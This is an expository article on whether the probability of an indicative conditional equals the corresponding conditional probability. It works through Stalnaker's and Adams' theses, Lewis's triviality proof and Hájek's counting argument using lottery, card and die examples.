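# Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities: Hájek's arguments and their formal treatment

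## Two quantities and the claim that they are equal

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is how likely B is once one takes A for granted. Logicians have disputed the meaning of "if" since antiquity, while conditional probability has a standard textbook formula. But people tend to use the word "if" when they put a conditional probability into plain English, which raises the question of whether the probability of a conditional is equal to the corresponding conditional probability.

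In 1970 Robert Stalnaker proposed that the probability of a conditional always equals the corresponding conditional probability. Six years later David Lewis proved that, on natural assumptions, this cannot be true, and Alan Hájek later added proofs that ruled out several ways of avoiding Lewis's conclusion. Philosophers call these proofs triviality results because they show that the equality can hold only for probability functions too simple to describe anyone's real beliefs.

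### A lottery with three tickets

A lottery has three tickets, numbered 1, 2 and 3, each with the same chance of winning. Exactly one ticket has won, but nobody has heard the result.

There are three possible worlds to consider, one for each winner. A possible world is a way things might be, complete in every respect that matters. Ciardelli and Ommundsen point out in *Probabilities of conditionals* that it need not be complete in other respects, so three worlds are enough even though they leave the colour of the tickets open. A proposition is the set of worlds in which some sentence is true. Let A be "ticket 1 or 2 won", which is the set of the first two worlds, and B be "ticket 1 won", which is the set containing only the first. Three worlds yield eight propositions, including the empty set, which is true in no world, and the set of all three, which is true in every world.

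A probability function P gives each world a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Here each world has weight 1/3, so P(A) = 2/3 and P(B) = 1/3. These numbers represent degrees of belief, or how confident a reasonable person would be in each proposition before hearing the result.

Now suppose that this person learns that ticket 3 lost. The third world drops out, and the weights of the other two, which add up to only 2/3, have to grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. Each becomes 1/2. This way of changing one's mind is conditionalization, and its result is the conditional probability. The ratio formula puts it in one line:

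P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

In the lottery, this is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. The formula is undefined when P(A) is 0, which is one reason Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, denies that it is an adequate analysis of conditional probability.

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, used bets to explain why this ratio deserves to be called a probability. A bet on B on the condition that A wins if both are true, loses if A is true and B false, and is off if A is false. In the lottery, a one-dollar bet of this kind at even odds gains a dollar if ticket 1 won, loses a dollar if ticket 2 won, and returns the stake if ticket 3 won. Two ordinary bets produce the same result. The fair odds on any single ticket are two to one, so the bettor can put two thirds of a dollar on ticket 1 and one third on ticket 3. If ticket 1 won, the first bet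 gains 4/3 of a dollar and the second loses 1/3, for a net gain of one dollar. If ticket 2 won, the bettor loses both stakes, which total one dollar. If ticket 3 won, the second bet gains 2/3 of a dollar and the first loses 2/3, so the bettor breaks even. Since the ordinary bets are fair, the conditional bet is fair too, and even odds correspond to a probability of 1/2. Stalnaker argues that this works for any A and B, as long as A might be true, and always gives the ratio formula.

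### What number belongs to the sentence?

The sentence to compare with this ratio is "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won", or A → B for short. It is an indicative conditional, the kind people use when they do not know whether the antecedent is true. Hájek (2014) uses a familiar pair of sentences to contrast indicative and counterfactual conditionals. Nearly everyone would assert the indicative "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did", which is not true of the counterfactual "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have". The dispute over probabilities of conditionals mostly concerns indicatives.

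The oldest account of "if" makes its probability easy to compute. Philo of Megara, a logician of antiquity, held that "if A then B" is true unless A is true and B false. Modern logic has the same connective under the name of the material conditional, and "not A, or B" is another way to write it. One can set it beside the plain conjunction "A and B" and count worlds:

| Sentence | Ticket 1 won | Ticket 2 won | Ticket 3 won | Probability |
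|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 or 2 won) | true | true | false | 2/3 |
| B (1 won) | true | false | false | 1/3 |
| A and B | true | false | false | 1/3 |
| Not A, or B | true | false | true | 2/3 |

The conjunction has probability 1/3, the material conditional has probability 2/3, and the conditional probability is 1/2. The last seems right for the English sentence, and we can reach it without the ratio formula. Whoever accepts "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" should reject "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 2 won", and vice versa. The two sentences also seem to exhaust the options, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Since the tickets are equally likely to win, the sentences must be equally probable, which gives each a probability of 1/2. Their probabilities would add up to 4/3 if they were material conditionals and to 2/3 if they were conjunctions. The conjunction reading also gives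 "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 or 2 won" a probability of only 2/3, although that sentence is certain.

Cards make the same impression. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024), in *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, ask how probable it is that a card from a standard pack is an ace if it is a spade. They answer 1/13, and ask what else it could be. The material conditional gives something else by a wide margin. It is false only for the twelve spades that are not aces, so it has a probability of 40/52, or 10/13. In general the probability of the material conditional exceeds the conditional probability by

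P(not A) × P(not B|A),

which is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 in the lottery. The two agree only when A is certain or when A makes B certain. If A is very improbable, the material conditional is almost certain whatever B may be.

Schwarz's *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* discusses an early, abandoned textbook manuscript by Lewis. In it, Lewis remarks that the common reading of conditional probability as "the probability of C if A" suggests equating it with the probability of the material conditional, and that this equation is plainly false.

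None of this quite refutes the view that "if" has the material conditional's truth conditions. The view already had well-known oddities. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces to Hugh MacColl in 1908, is that for any John, either "if John is a physician, he is red-haired" or "if John is red-haired, he is a physician" must be true. Jackson (1979), in *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, still defends the view. He grants that nobody would assert that if the sun vanishes ten minutes from now, the earth will still have daylight eight minutes later, although the material conditional is almost certainly true because the sun will almost certainly not vanish. He argues that fitness for assertion depends on more than probable truth. Anyone who defends the view this way must say that people who answer "1/2" in the lottery are reporting something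 other than the probability that the sentence is true.

### A probability and a ratio

Agreeing on the number 1/2 does not settle whether it is the probability of a proposition. If A → B is a sentence that is true in some worlds and false in others, as "ticket 1 won" is, then P(A → B) is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. P(B|A), by contrast, is one such total divided by another. The quotient always lies between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that any proposition has it as its probability, just as families in a town may have 1.7 children on average without any family having 1.7 children.

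In the lottery, the eight propositions have probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none matches the conditional probability of 1/2. *Revisiting the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (Węgrecki and Wroński 2023) opens with a space of exactly this structure, and Hájek built a general argument on the same mismatch. "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is surely true if ticket 1 won and surely false if ticket 2 won. If the conditional is also true when ticket 3 won, its probability is 2/3, and if it is false there, its probability is 1/3. To have probability 1/2, it would have to be true in one half of the third world and false in the other, but the lottery as described so far doesn't divide that world.

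The same difference appears in bets. The conditional bet was off if ticket 3 won, but a bet on a proposition is always settled, because the proposition is either true or false whichever ticket won. Anyone who identifies the two quantities is therefore committed to the conditional being either true or false when its antecedent is false, a case that the conditional probability excludes.

### Ramsey, Stalnaker and Adams

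The idea of connecting the two quantities goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In a passage published in 1931, he described two people who argue over "if p, then q?" while both are in doubt about p. They add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge", argue about q on that basis, and so fix their degrees of belief in q given p. Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test. One assesses a conditional by supposing its antecedent and then judging its consequent. Ciardelli and Ommundsen observe that where conditionalization is a good model of the supposing, the result is P(B|A). In the lottery, one supposes that ticket 3 lost, sets aside the third world, and finds that ticket 1 wins in half of the remaining worlds.

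Ramsey's remarks support the number 1/2 better than they support the existence of a proposition with that probability. He treated "if p, q" and "if p, not q" as contradictories only "in a sense". He also said that these degrees of belief become void if p turns out false, much as a conditional bet does, which is not how one would ordinarily describe degrees of belief in a proposition.

Stalnaker took the further step. He introduced conditional propositions as propositions whose probability equals the conditional probability of the consequent on the antecedent, so that the probability of the proposition "if Nixon is nominated then Johnson will win" must be the probability that Johnson will win on the condition that Nixon is nominated. Stalnaker's Thesis is accordingly the claim that

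P(A → B) = P(B|A), whenever P(A) is above 0.

The claim has several other names. Van Fraassen (2024) also calls it the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability (CCCP), Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz call it PCCP, and others call it the Equation. Stalnaker himself soon gave up the claim.

Ernest Adams, who began publishing on the logic of conditionals in 1965, made a claim that looks similar. Most writers now use the name "Adams' Thesis" for the claim that the assertability of a simple indicative conditional, "if A, then B", equals P(B|A). Assertability is roughly how fit a sentence is to be asserted, given what the speaker believes.

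Stalnaker's Thesis is about the probability that a conditional is true, so it presupposes that conditionals are true or false. Adams' Thesis does not presuppose this, and Adams denied that conditionals have truth values. The theses also differ in scope. Adams' Thesis covers only simple conditionals, which contain no other conditionals. Stalnaker's Thesis covers all conditionals, including "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did", whose consequent is itself a conditional. The wider scope matters because the triviality results depend on how a conditional combines with other sentences.

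Writers use the name "Adams' Thesis" in different ways. Ciardelli and Ommundsen use it for the claim that the *probability* of an indicative conditional is the conditional probability, because Adams spoke of assertability only in his early work and deliberately wrote "probability" later. They do not think that there are two theses here. Hájek, in *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, complains that it is unclear exactly what Adams' Thesis is, and offers some precise statements of his own.

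Once the two theses are distinguished, Stalnaker's Thesis could be used to explain Adams' Thesis. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, took Adams' Thesis to be well established but argued that this explanation, which he called the nicest, cannot be right. It relies on the idea that a sentence is ordinarily assertable to the degree that the speaker thinks it probably true. If the truth conditions of A → B also guaranteed that its probability was P(B|A), Adams' Thesis would follow for simple conditionals. Lewis held that Adams' Thesis is true even though Stalnaker's fails, so it needs a different explanation.

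### Four scopes

Stalnaker's equation leaves open whether it must hold for every probability function P or only for those that could represent somebody's beliefs. It also leaves open whether the arrow must stand for the same conditional for all of these functions.

The second question is whether the conditional may vary with the believer. Suppose Anna thinks the lottery was fair, while Ben suspects that ticket 1 had twice the chance of either of the others. Anna's conditional probability that ticket 1 won, given that ticket 1 or 2 won, is 1/2, and Ben's is 2/3. If the conditional must be the same for both, a single set of worlds must have probability 1/2 for Anna and 2/3 for Ben. If it may vary, each can have a different set, which is a much easier condition to meet. But then when Anna says "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" and Ben repeats her words, they may be expressing different propositions,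 and it becomes harder to say what they disagree about.

The two questions have two possible answers each, so there are four versions of the thesis. Alan Hájek and Ned Hall set them out in *The Hypothesis of the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (1994), where they use the word "tailoring" for the versions in which the conditional may vary from one probability function to the next.

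| Version | Claim | Main arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | One conditional satisfies the equation for every probability function. | Lewis's first triviality result |
| Belief function | One conditional satisfies the equation for every probability function that could represent a rational person's beliefs. | Lewis's three later results; Hájek's argument from the revision of beliefs |
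| Universal tailoring | For every probability function, some conditional or other satisfies the equation. | Hájek's counting argument |
| Belief function tailoring | For every probability function that could represent a rational person's beliefs, some conditional or other satisfies the equation. | Hájek's counting argument, if beliefs can be as coarse as it requires |

The universal version is the strongest and implies the other three. Belief function tailoring is the weakest, so refuting it would refute all four. The other two versions are independent of each other, so an argument against one may not refute the other.

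Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, began with the universal version. A defender can give that version up at little loss, since people interested in the meaning of "if" care about probability functions that describe beliefs, not about every probability function. Lewis agreed, and the rest of his work on the subject concerns the belief function version. There he needed to assume that if a function could describe someone's beliefs, so could the function that results when that person takes in new evidence. He said explicitly that his arguments do not apply to the rival hypothesis that the conditional is fitted to each function separately.

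Hájek aims his counting argument at this gap. A single probability function for which no conditional makes the two quantities equal would refute universal tailoring, and the function for the three-ticket lottery is a candidate. The example has less force against belief function tailoring, because a defender can reply that nobody's beliefs are confined to three worlds, and that a real person also has opinions about the weather, the ticket seller and much else, which split each of the three worlds into many. Hájek's verdicts in his doctoral dissertation, *The Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (1993), reflect this difference: he counts the first version refuted and the second moribund by the end of his historical survey, claims to refute the third himself, and says only that the fourth is in serious doubt.

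### What the thesis would settle

Stalnaker hoped to use the equation to settle which inferences with "if" are valid. There was little agreement on that question, whereas probability theory was well established. A simple version of the method uses the rule that the conclusion of a valid single-premise inference is never less probable than its premise. If Stalnaker's Thesis is true, the lottery is enough to rule out some inferences that the material conditional allows.

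For instance, the inference from "not A" to "if A, then B" is valid for the material conditional but invalid here, because the premise can be more probable than the conclusion. In the lottery, "neither ticket 1 nor ticket 2 won" has a probability of 1/3, while "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 3 won" would have a probability of 0. Strengthening the antecedent is also invalid. "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" would have a probability of 1/2, but adding "and ticket 1 did not win" to the antecedent would reduce it to 0. The conditional would always be at least as probable as the conjunction and at most as probable as the material conditional (the lottery gives 1/3 for the conjunction, 1/2 for the conditional and 2/3 for the material conditional). This fits the idea that "A and B" entails "if A, B", which in turn entails "not A, or B".

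Stalnaker needed more than the equation to get a complete logic, because the equation leaves open how probable a conditional is given some further sentence C. The obvious addition is P(A → B|C) = P(B|A and C), but he rejected it as too strong because it would give probability 1 to every conditional whose antecedent is known to be false. Suppose A is known to be false. Then not A has probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and P(A → B) equals P(A → B|not A). By the proposed addition, this equals P(B|A and not A), which is 1 because Stalnaker's convention assigns 1 to everything given an impossible condition. He instead required that, for each C, the function whose value for B given A is P(A → B|C) also satisfy the original equation, and that the same hold for the functions constructed from it in the same way, without end.

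The resulting logic is a system Stalnaker called C2. One of its more contentious laws is that, for any possible A, either "if A, B" or "if A, not B" is true. This supports the idea that exactly one of the two lottery conditionals is true. Stalnaker had already derived C2 from an account of truth on which the antecedent selects a possible world and the conditional is true if its consequent is true in that world. He argued for both starting points on the grounds that they lead to the same system despite being so different.

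If the thesis were true, indicative conditionals would express propositions, and these could not in general be material conditionals. Conditional probability would also be the ordinary probability of a proposition, so talk of "the probability of B, if A" would be exact. In his dissertation, Hájek argues that philosophers have accepted as dogma that the ratio formula is the one correct analysis of conditional probability. He concludes from the thesis's failure that the phrase "the probability of B, if A" is ambiguous between the ratio and the probability of a conditional, which is a different number.

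## Hájek's counting argument

In the three-ticket lottery, P(B|A) is 1/2, and no proposition has that probability. In *Probabilities of Conditionals: Revisited* (1989), Alan Hájek proved that the same mismatch occurs in every probability function that has finitely many values, except for some very simple ones. Stalnaker's Thesis requires every conditional probability to equal the ordinary probability of some proposition, and Hájek showed that there are too few distinct ordinary probabilities to match all the conditional ones. In *Triviality Results, Conditional Probability, and Restrictor Conditionals*, Vandenburgh (2020) calls the proof the "Wallflower argument", after the word for someone without a partner at a dance.

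### Equal chances

In the three-ticket lottery, propositions have four different probabilities: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The conditional probabilities depend on how many tickets the condition leaves in play. If it leaves all three, the possible values are the same four. If it leaves two, each ticket has a probability of 1/2, so the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1. If it leaves one, every proposition has a probability of 0 or 1. Conditional probabilities therefore take five different values, and one of them, 1/2, is not the unconditional probability of any proposition.

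Now suppose that there are n tickets with equal chances. Every proposition is true in some whole number k of the n worlds, so its probability is k/n. If we take it for granted that the last ticket lost, n − 1 equally likely tickets remain, and the conditional probability that ticket 1 won is 1/(n − 1). For some proposition to have this probability, there would have to be a whole number k such that

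1/(n − 1) = k/n, which means that k = n/(n − 1) = 1 + 1/(n − 1).

When n is at least 3, the fraction 1/(n − 1) is greater than 0 and at most 1/2, so k would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2 and could not be a whole number. With four tickets, for instance, the conditional probability is 1/3, which falls between 1/4 and 2/4.

The shortage gets worse as the number of tickets, n, increases. The conditional probabilities in a fair lottery are all the fractions between 0 and 1 whose denominator is at most n, and their number grows roughly with the square of n.

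| Tickets | Different probabilities of propositions | Different conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 |
| 100 | 101 | 3,045 |

### Unequal chances

Hájek's theorem also covers worlds that are not equally likely. Ben suspects that ticket 1 is twice as likely to have won as either of the others, so he gives the three worlds probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every proposition then has a probability of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. His conditional probability for ticket 1, given that ticket 1 or 2 won, is 2/3, which no proposition has.

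If a probability function has finitely many values and at least three worlds with positive probability, it has more distinct conditional probabilities than distinct unconditional ones. Every unconditional probability is also a conditional one, because P(B) is the probability of B given the set of all worlds. To prove the result, it is therefore enough to find one conditional probability that doesn't equal any unconditional probability.

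Demir (2017), in *Stalnaker’s Hypothesis*, reconstructs Hájek's proof step by step. Leave out any worlds with probability 0 and number the others so that their probabilities never decrease:

0 < p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ, where n is at least 3.

There are two cases, depending on whether the largest probability, pₙ, is below 1/2. Demir works through the case where pₙ < 1/2. The other case is shorter, so it comes first here.

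Suppose that pₙ is at least 1/2, as it is for Ben. The probability of world n, given that world 1 is not the actual world, is pₙ/(1 − p₁). This is more than pₙ but less than pₙ + p₁. The second inequality simplifies to pₙ + p₁ < 1 when both sides are multiplied by 1 − p₁, and this holds as long as there is a third world. But no proposition has a probability strictly between pₙ and pₙ + p₁. A proposition that contains world n and any other world has a probability of at least pₙ + p₁. A proposition without world n has a probability of at most 1 − pₙ, which is no more than pₙ because pₙ is at least 1/2. In Ben's case the conditional probability is 2/3, and no proposition has a probability strictly between 1/2 and 3/4.

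Now suppose that pₙ is below 1/2. For each world i from 2 to n, the probability of world 1 given that world i is not actual is p₁/(1 − pᵢ). Since pᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1/2, this conditional probability is strictly between p₁ and 2p₁, and hence strictly between p₁ and p₁ + p₂. A proposition that contains two or more worlds has a probability of at least p₁ + p₂, so the only possible partners are single worlds, with probabilities from the list p₂, …, pₙ.

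A larger pᵢ gives a larger p₁/(1 − pᵢ). The list of conditional probabilities therefore contains exactly as many different numbers as the list p₂, …, pₙ, and in the same order. If every number on the first list also occurs on the second, the smallest must equal the smallest, the next must equal the next, and so on. This means that, for every i from 2 to n,

p₁/(1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ, or p₁ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

For numbers below 1/2, x(1 − x) increases with x, so only one such number can satisfy the equation. Therefore p₂, …, pₙ are all equal.

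Given that world 1 is not actual, the probability of world 2 is p₂/(1 − p₁), which the earlier calculation shows is strictly between p₂ and p₂ + p₁. But single worlds now have probabilities of at most p₂, and propositions containing more than one world have probabilities of at least p₂ + p₁. So no proposition has a probability equal to this value, which completes the proof.

The last step is needed because some lotteries pass every earlier test. Suppose the three tickets have chances of about 0.236, 0.382 and 0.382. Given that ticket 3 lost, ticket 1 has a probability of winning of 0.236/0.618, or about 0.382, which is also the unconditional probability that ticket 2 wins. But given that ticket 1 lost, tickets 2 and 3 each have a probability of 1/2, and no proposition has that unconditional probability. The nearest values are 0.382 and 0.618.

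The proof fails when there are only two worlds, because the thesis is true there. Suppose the worlds are the two outcomes of a coin toss. If a condition leaves both outcomes open, the conditional probability of B is the probability of B, so B itself can serve as the conditional. If it leaves only one open, the conditional probability of B is 1 or 0, so a proposition true in both worlds or in neither can serve. Demir therefore calls the thesis trivially true in such models. This does little to support the thesis for people whose opinions distinguish more than two possibilities.

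### How large is the mismatch?

In a fair lottery with n tickets, the probabilities of propositions are spaced 1/n apart, so some proposition always has a probability within 1/(2n) of any given conditional probability. With a million tickets, that difference is at most one in two million. A defender might therefore claim only that the probability of a conditional is approximately equal to the corresponding conditional probability.

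Unequal chances can make the mismatch large no matter how many worlds there are. Suppose ticket 1 has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and a thousand other tickets, numbered 2 to 1001, share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The probability that one of tickets 2 to 501 won, given that ticket 1 lost, is 1/2. But any proposition that is true if ticket 1 won has a probability of at least 0.9, and any other has a probability of at most 0.1, so every proposition's probability differs from 1/2 by at least 0.4. The approximate version therefore avoids the counting argument only if no single world has much of the probability.

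### What the argument does without

Lewis's first proof, as Boylan and Mandelkern present it in *Triviality and Tenability*, relies on the assumptions that a rational probability function remains rational after conditionalization and that "if" means the same for people with different beliefs. Van Fraassen rejects both assumptions. He argues that the class of functions that satisfy the thesis cannot be closed under conditionalization, and doubts that the sentences of a common language have the same content for speakers with different subjective probabilities.

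None of this affects the counting argument, which concerns one person's probabilities at one time. Whatever Anna and Ben mean by "if", Anna has no proposition with probability 1/2, and Ben has none with probability 2/3. Neither needs to learn anything for the problem to arise. This is why Hájek could use the argument against the tailoring versions of the thesis. According to Demir, every triviality result rests on closure under some way of revising beliefs or on a conditional whose meaning does not vary with the probability function, and Hájek's 1989 proof is perhaps the most famous argument that needs neither.

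The argument also requires no logic of conditionals. Its only assumption about the arrow is that it takes two propositions and returns a third. Hájek does not need to assume that the lottery conditional is true if ticket 1 won and false if ticket 2 won, that "A and B" entails "if A, B", or that "if A, B" together with A entails B. A defender may choose any of the eight propositions as the meaning of the conditional, and its probability will still differ from the conditional probability. So the argument cannot be avoided by giving "if" different truth conditions over the same worlds.

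Because the argument assumes so little, it can only refute the thesis. Even if some proposition has the same probability as C given A, that proposition may not be the conditional "if A, then C". *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) gives an example with four equally likely worlds, one for each way in which A and C can be true or false. The conditional probability of C given A is 1/2, and several propositions have that probability. But on Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true in a world if C is true in the closest world where A is true. If the world where A and C are both true is the closest A-world to both of the worlds where A is false, the conditional is true in three of the four worlds and has a probability of 3/4. If the world where A is true and C is false is closest to both, the probability is 1/4.

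A fair die raises a similar problem. Van Fraassen considers the sentence "if the outcome is two or six, then it is six", which must have a probability of 3/6 if the thesis is true. Some propositions about the outcome have that probability. But if we assume the conditional is true when the die lands six and false when it lands two, it must be true for exactly two of the other four outcomes. Any of six pairs would give the right probability, and nothing in the meaning of the sentence seems to single out one of them. The counting argument also still applies to other conditionals about the die. For example, the probability of a six given that the outcome is not one is 1/5, and no proposition about the outcome has that probability.

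### Do beliefs have only finitely many values?

Splitting the three worlds more finely does not help as long as their number stays finite. Suppose Anna also has opinions about how a tossed coin landed. There are now six equally likely worlds, and any three of them have a total probability of 1/2. But the finer division also creates new conditional probabilities. If we exclude only the world where ticket 3 won and the coin landed tails, the conditional probability that ticket 1 won and the coin landed heads is 1/5, which is not a multiple of 1/6. Węgrecki and Wroński prove that some finite enlargement always supplies partners for conditionals about the original propositions, but by Hájek's theorem no finite enlargement can supply partners for all the conditionals about its own propositions.

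The theorem concerns the number of different probabilities, so it can apply even if there are infinitely many worlds. If a function has finitely many values, it has a smallest positive value, say 1/50. There can then be at most fifty mutually exclusive propositions with positive probability. So the function divides the possibilities into finitely many blocks and assigns no probabilities to any finer division, except perhaps one that splits off parts with probability 0. The proof uses these blocks in place of worlds. For example, someone may know that the winner could live in infinitely many places and still have only coarse opinions about the lottery.

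The counting argument can fail when there are infinitely many values. In a lottery with infinitely many tickets, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every number between 0 and 1 is the probability of some set of tickets, because every such number can be written in binary. Every conditional probability therefore equals the unconditional probability of some set of tickets.

But the problem returns under one modest assumption about "if", that wherever A is true, "if A, B" is true exactly when B is. Let A be "ticket 1 lost" and B be "ticket 2 won". The conditional probability of B given A is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. Among the worlds where ticket 1 lost, the conditional is true only in the one where ticket 2 won, which contributes 1/4. For the conditional's probability to equal 1/2, the world where ticket 1 won would have to contribute another 1/4. But that world has a probability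 of 1/2, and the conditional is either true or false in it, so the conditional's probability is either 3/4 or 1/4. The same problem arises for any world with positive probability, provided that the rest of the space contains at least two parts with positive probability.

So a believer for whom the thesis holds without restriction cannot give positive probability to any individual world. Węgrecki and Wroński draw a slightly stronger conclusion from earlier work by Hall and van Fraassen. If the arrow meets some minimal conditions, the thesis holds in a space with more than two worlds only if every proposition with positive probability contains propositions of every smaller probability. They remark that such spaces are huge, and that people who care about only a few propositions might not want to have to use one.

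Some people's beliefs may be like this. If Anna thinks of a pointer that could stop at any angle, and regards all angles as equally likely, she has a proposition for every probability from 0 to 1. But people have limited memory and can tell only so many degrees of confidence apart, so it is hard to believe that anyone's opinions literally have infinitely many values. A defender can answer that probability functions are idealizations in any case.

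Coarse beliefs don't seem irrational, however. Someone could have sensible opinions about the three tickets and none about pointers, and still understand "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" and give it a probability of 1/2. If such a person is possible, the thesis is false even for rational beliefs. And if the thesis is true of Anna only because of her opinions about the pointer, then in the cases where ticket 3 won, her conditional must be true at some pointer angles and false at others, although she was talking about the lottery.

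### Must the conditional come from the same worlds?

Hájek's argument also assumes that A → B is a proposition in the same space as A and B. This assumption is part of the thesis as usually stated, rather than an added theory of conditionals, because the same function P appears on both sides of P(A → B) = P(B|A). In the lottery, P assigns numbers to eight sets of worlds, so if it assigns a number to A → B, then A → B must be one of the eight. Demir remarks that it is hard to think of a less controversial assumption than that A → B is a proposition whenever A and B are.

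Demir nevertheless argues that the proof is circular, disputing the claim that only single worlds can have a probability strictly between p₁ and p₁ + p₂. Demir points out that this does not follow from the ordering of the worlds' probabilities and that Hájek gives no other justification. If Stalnaker's Thesis is true, every conditional probability in that range is also the probability of a conditional, so the range is not limited to the probabilities of single worlds. Demir concludes that the step amounts to denying the thesis.

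A natural reply, which Demir credits to correspondence with Hájek, is that propositions are sets of worlds. The probability of a set is the sum of its members' probabilities, so any set of two or more worlds has a probability of at least p₁ + p₂. Demir answers that if the thesis is true, a conditional can be a proposition without having the probability of any set of worlds, and that insisting otherwise again assumes the thesis is false.

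This seems wrong. If the premise that propositions are sets of worlds were a denial of the thesis, the two could never be true together, but both are true in the case of the coin. They conflict only when there are at least three worlds and finitely many values, and showing this requires a proof. The premises of any valid argument against the thesis cannot all be true if the thesis is, and that alone does not make the argument circular. Demir is right that one can consistently keep the thesis and reject the premise. But then a conditional has to be something other than a set of the listed worlds, and Demir does not explain what it would be.

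Other authors do offer explanations. One is that the list of worlds was too short. In *Boolean algebras of conditionals, probability and logic* (2020), an algebra built from three basic possibilities gives rise to an algebra of conditionals built from six. Another is that the probability of a conditional is not the probability that some proposition is true. Vandenburgh takes this view and holds that Hájek's argument does not apply to it. He allows that a conditional on its own may express a proposition, but denies that we assess its probability by adding up the worlds where that proposition is true.

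Hájek has since used the same counting argument against the claim that conditional probabilities measure assertability. He also thinks that a number which is not the probability of a proposition may not deserve to be called a probability. *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (Hájek 2014) raises this point against Dorothy Edgington, who holds that counterfactuals have probabilities but no truth values. Probability functions apply to an algebra, a collection that contains the negation of each of its members and the disjunction of any two. They are also additive, which means that the probability of a disjunction of incompatible sentences is the sum of their probabilities. But two sentences are incompatible if they cannot both be true, and it is unclear what this could mean for sentences that are never true or false. Hájek concludes that such conditionals have "quasi-probabilities"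 at best.

Hájek admits that the problem is manageable as long as the antecedent stays the same. In the lottery, "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" and "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 2 won" are incompatible in the sense that their consequents cannot both be true once we suppose that ticket 3 lost. Their values of 1/2 add up to 1, as they should. But he does not see how to extend this to conditionals with different antecedents. In the disjunction "either ticket 1 won if ticket 1 or 2 did, or ticket 3 won if ticket 2 or 3 did", each half has a conditional probability of 1/2, but there is no single supposition under which to compare them, and the ratio formula gives no value for the whole.

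## Arguments from learning: Lewis and Hájek

The counting argument applies only to people whose degrees of belief take finitely many values. Lewis's proof, which is thirteen years older, does not have this limit. It concerns what happens to the equation when someone learns something.

### Lewis's proof

Suppose Stalnaker's Thesis holds for every reasonable probability function, and let P be Anna's. Lewis needs two propositions A and B for which "A and B" and "A and not B" both have positive probability. In the lottery, both conjunctions have probability 1/3.

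Any proposition has a part where B is true and a part where B is false, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two parts. This is the law of total probability. Applied to the conditional, it gives

(1) P(A → B) = P(A → B|B) × P(B) + P(A → B|not B) × P(not B).

Now suppose Anna learns that B is true. If she conditionalizes, her new function P′ gives every proposition the probability that it used to have given B. If P′ is also reasonable, the thesis applies to it, and so

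(2) P(A → B|B) = P′(A → B) = P′(B|A) = 1.

The last step holds because she is now certain of B and remains certain of it when she supposes A. Suppose instead that she learns that B is false, and call the resulting function P″. By the same reasoning,

(3) P(A → B|not B) = P″(A → B) = P″(B|A) = 0.

Putting these two values into line 1 leaves

(4) P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).

The probability of the conditional therefore equals the probability of its consequent. In the lottery, "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" gets a probability of 1/3, the same as "ticket 1 won", although the thesis requires 1/2. Boylan and Mandelkern illustrate the result with "if the car crashes, the airbag will go off". Someone who trusts the car should be nearly certain of this conditional, and equally certain that the airbag will not go off today.

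By the thesis, P(A → B) also equals P(B|A), so line 4 implies that P(B|A) = P(B). This fails for some A and B whenever three mutually exclusive possibilities have positive probability. Let C, D and E be three such possibilities, and let A be "C or D". Then P(C|A) is P(C) divided by P(C) + P(D). The divisor is less than 1 because E has positive probability, so P(C|A) is greater than P(C). The thesis can therefore hold throughout a class of functions of the kind Lewis describes only if none of them gives positive probability to more than two mutually exclusive possibilities, like the outcomes of a coin toss. Such a function has at most four values, namely 0, 1 and the probabilities of the two possibilities.

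### Closure and a fixed meaning

Line 1 is a theorem of probability theory if A → B is a proposition. However, some who hold that if-clauses restrict a probability operator deny that the theorem applies to conditionals. Lines 2 and 3 depend on two further premises.

One of Lewis's assumptions is that the class of reasonable probability functions is closed under conditionalization. This means that conditionalizing any function in the class on any proposition to which it gives positive probability produces another function in the class. Lewis thought this a fair assumption because he took conditionalization to be the rational way to respond to evidence.

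The other premise is that the conditional keeps the same meaning throughout. In line 2, P(A → B|B) is the old probability, given B, of the proposition that Anna expressed before she learned anything. The thesis concerns the proposition that she expresses with the same words afterwards. The two values are guaranteed to be equal only if the two propositions are the same. Van Fraassen quotes Lewis's reason for thinking they are, which is that people could not disagree about a conditional or change their minds about one if its interpretation were not fixed.

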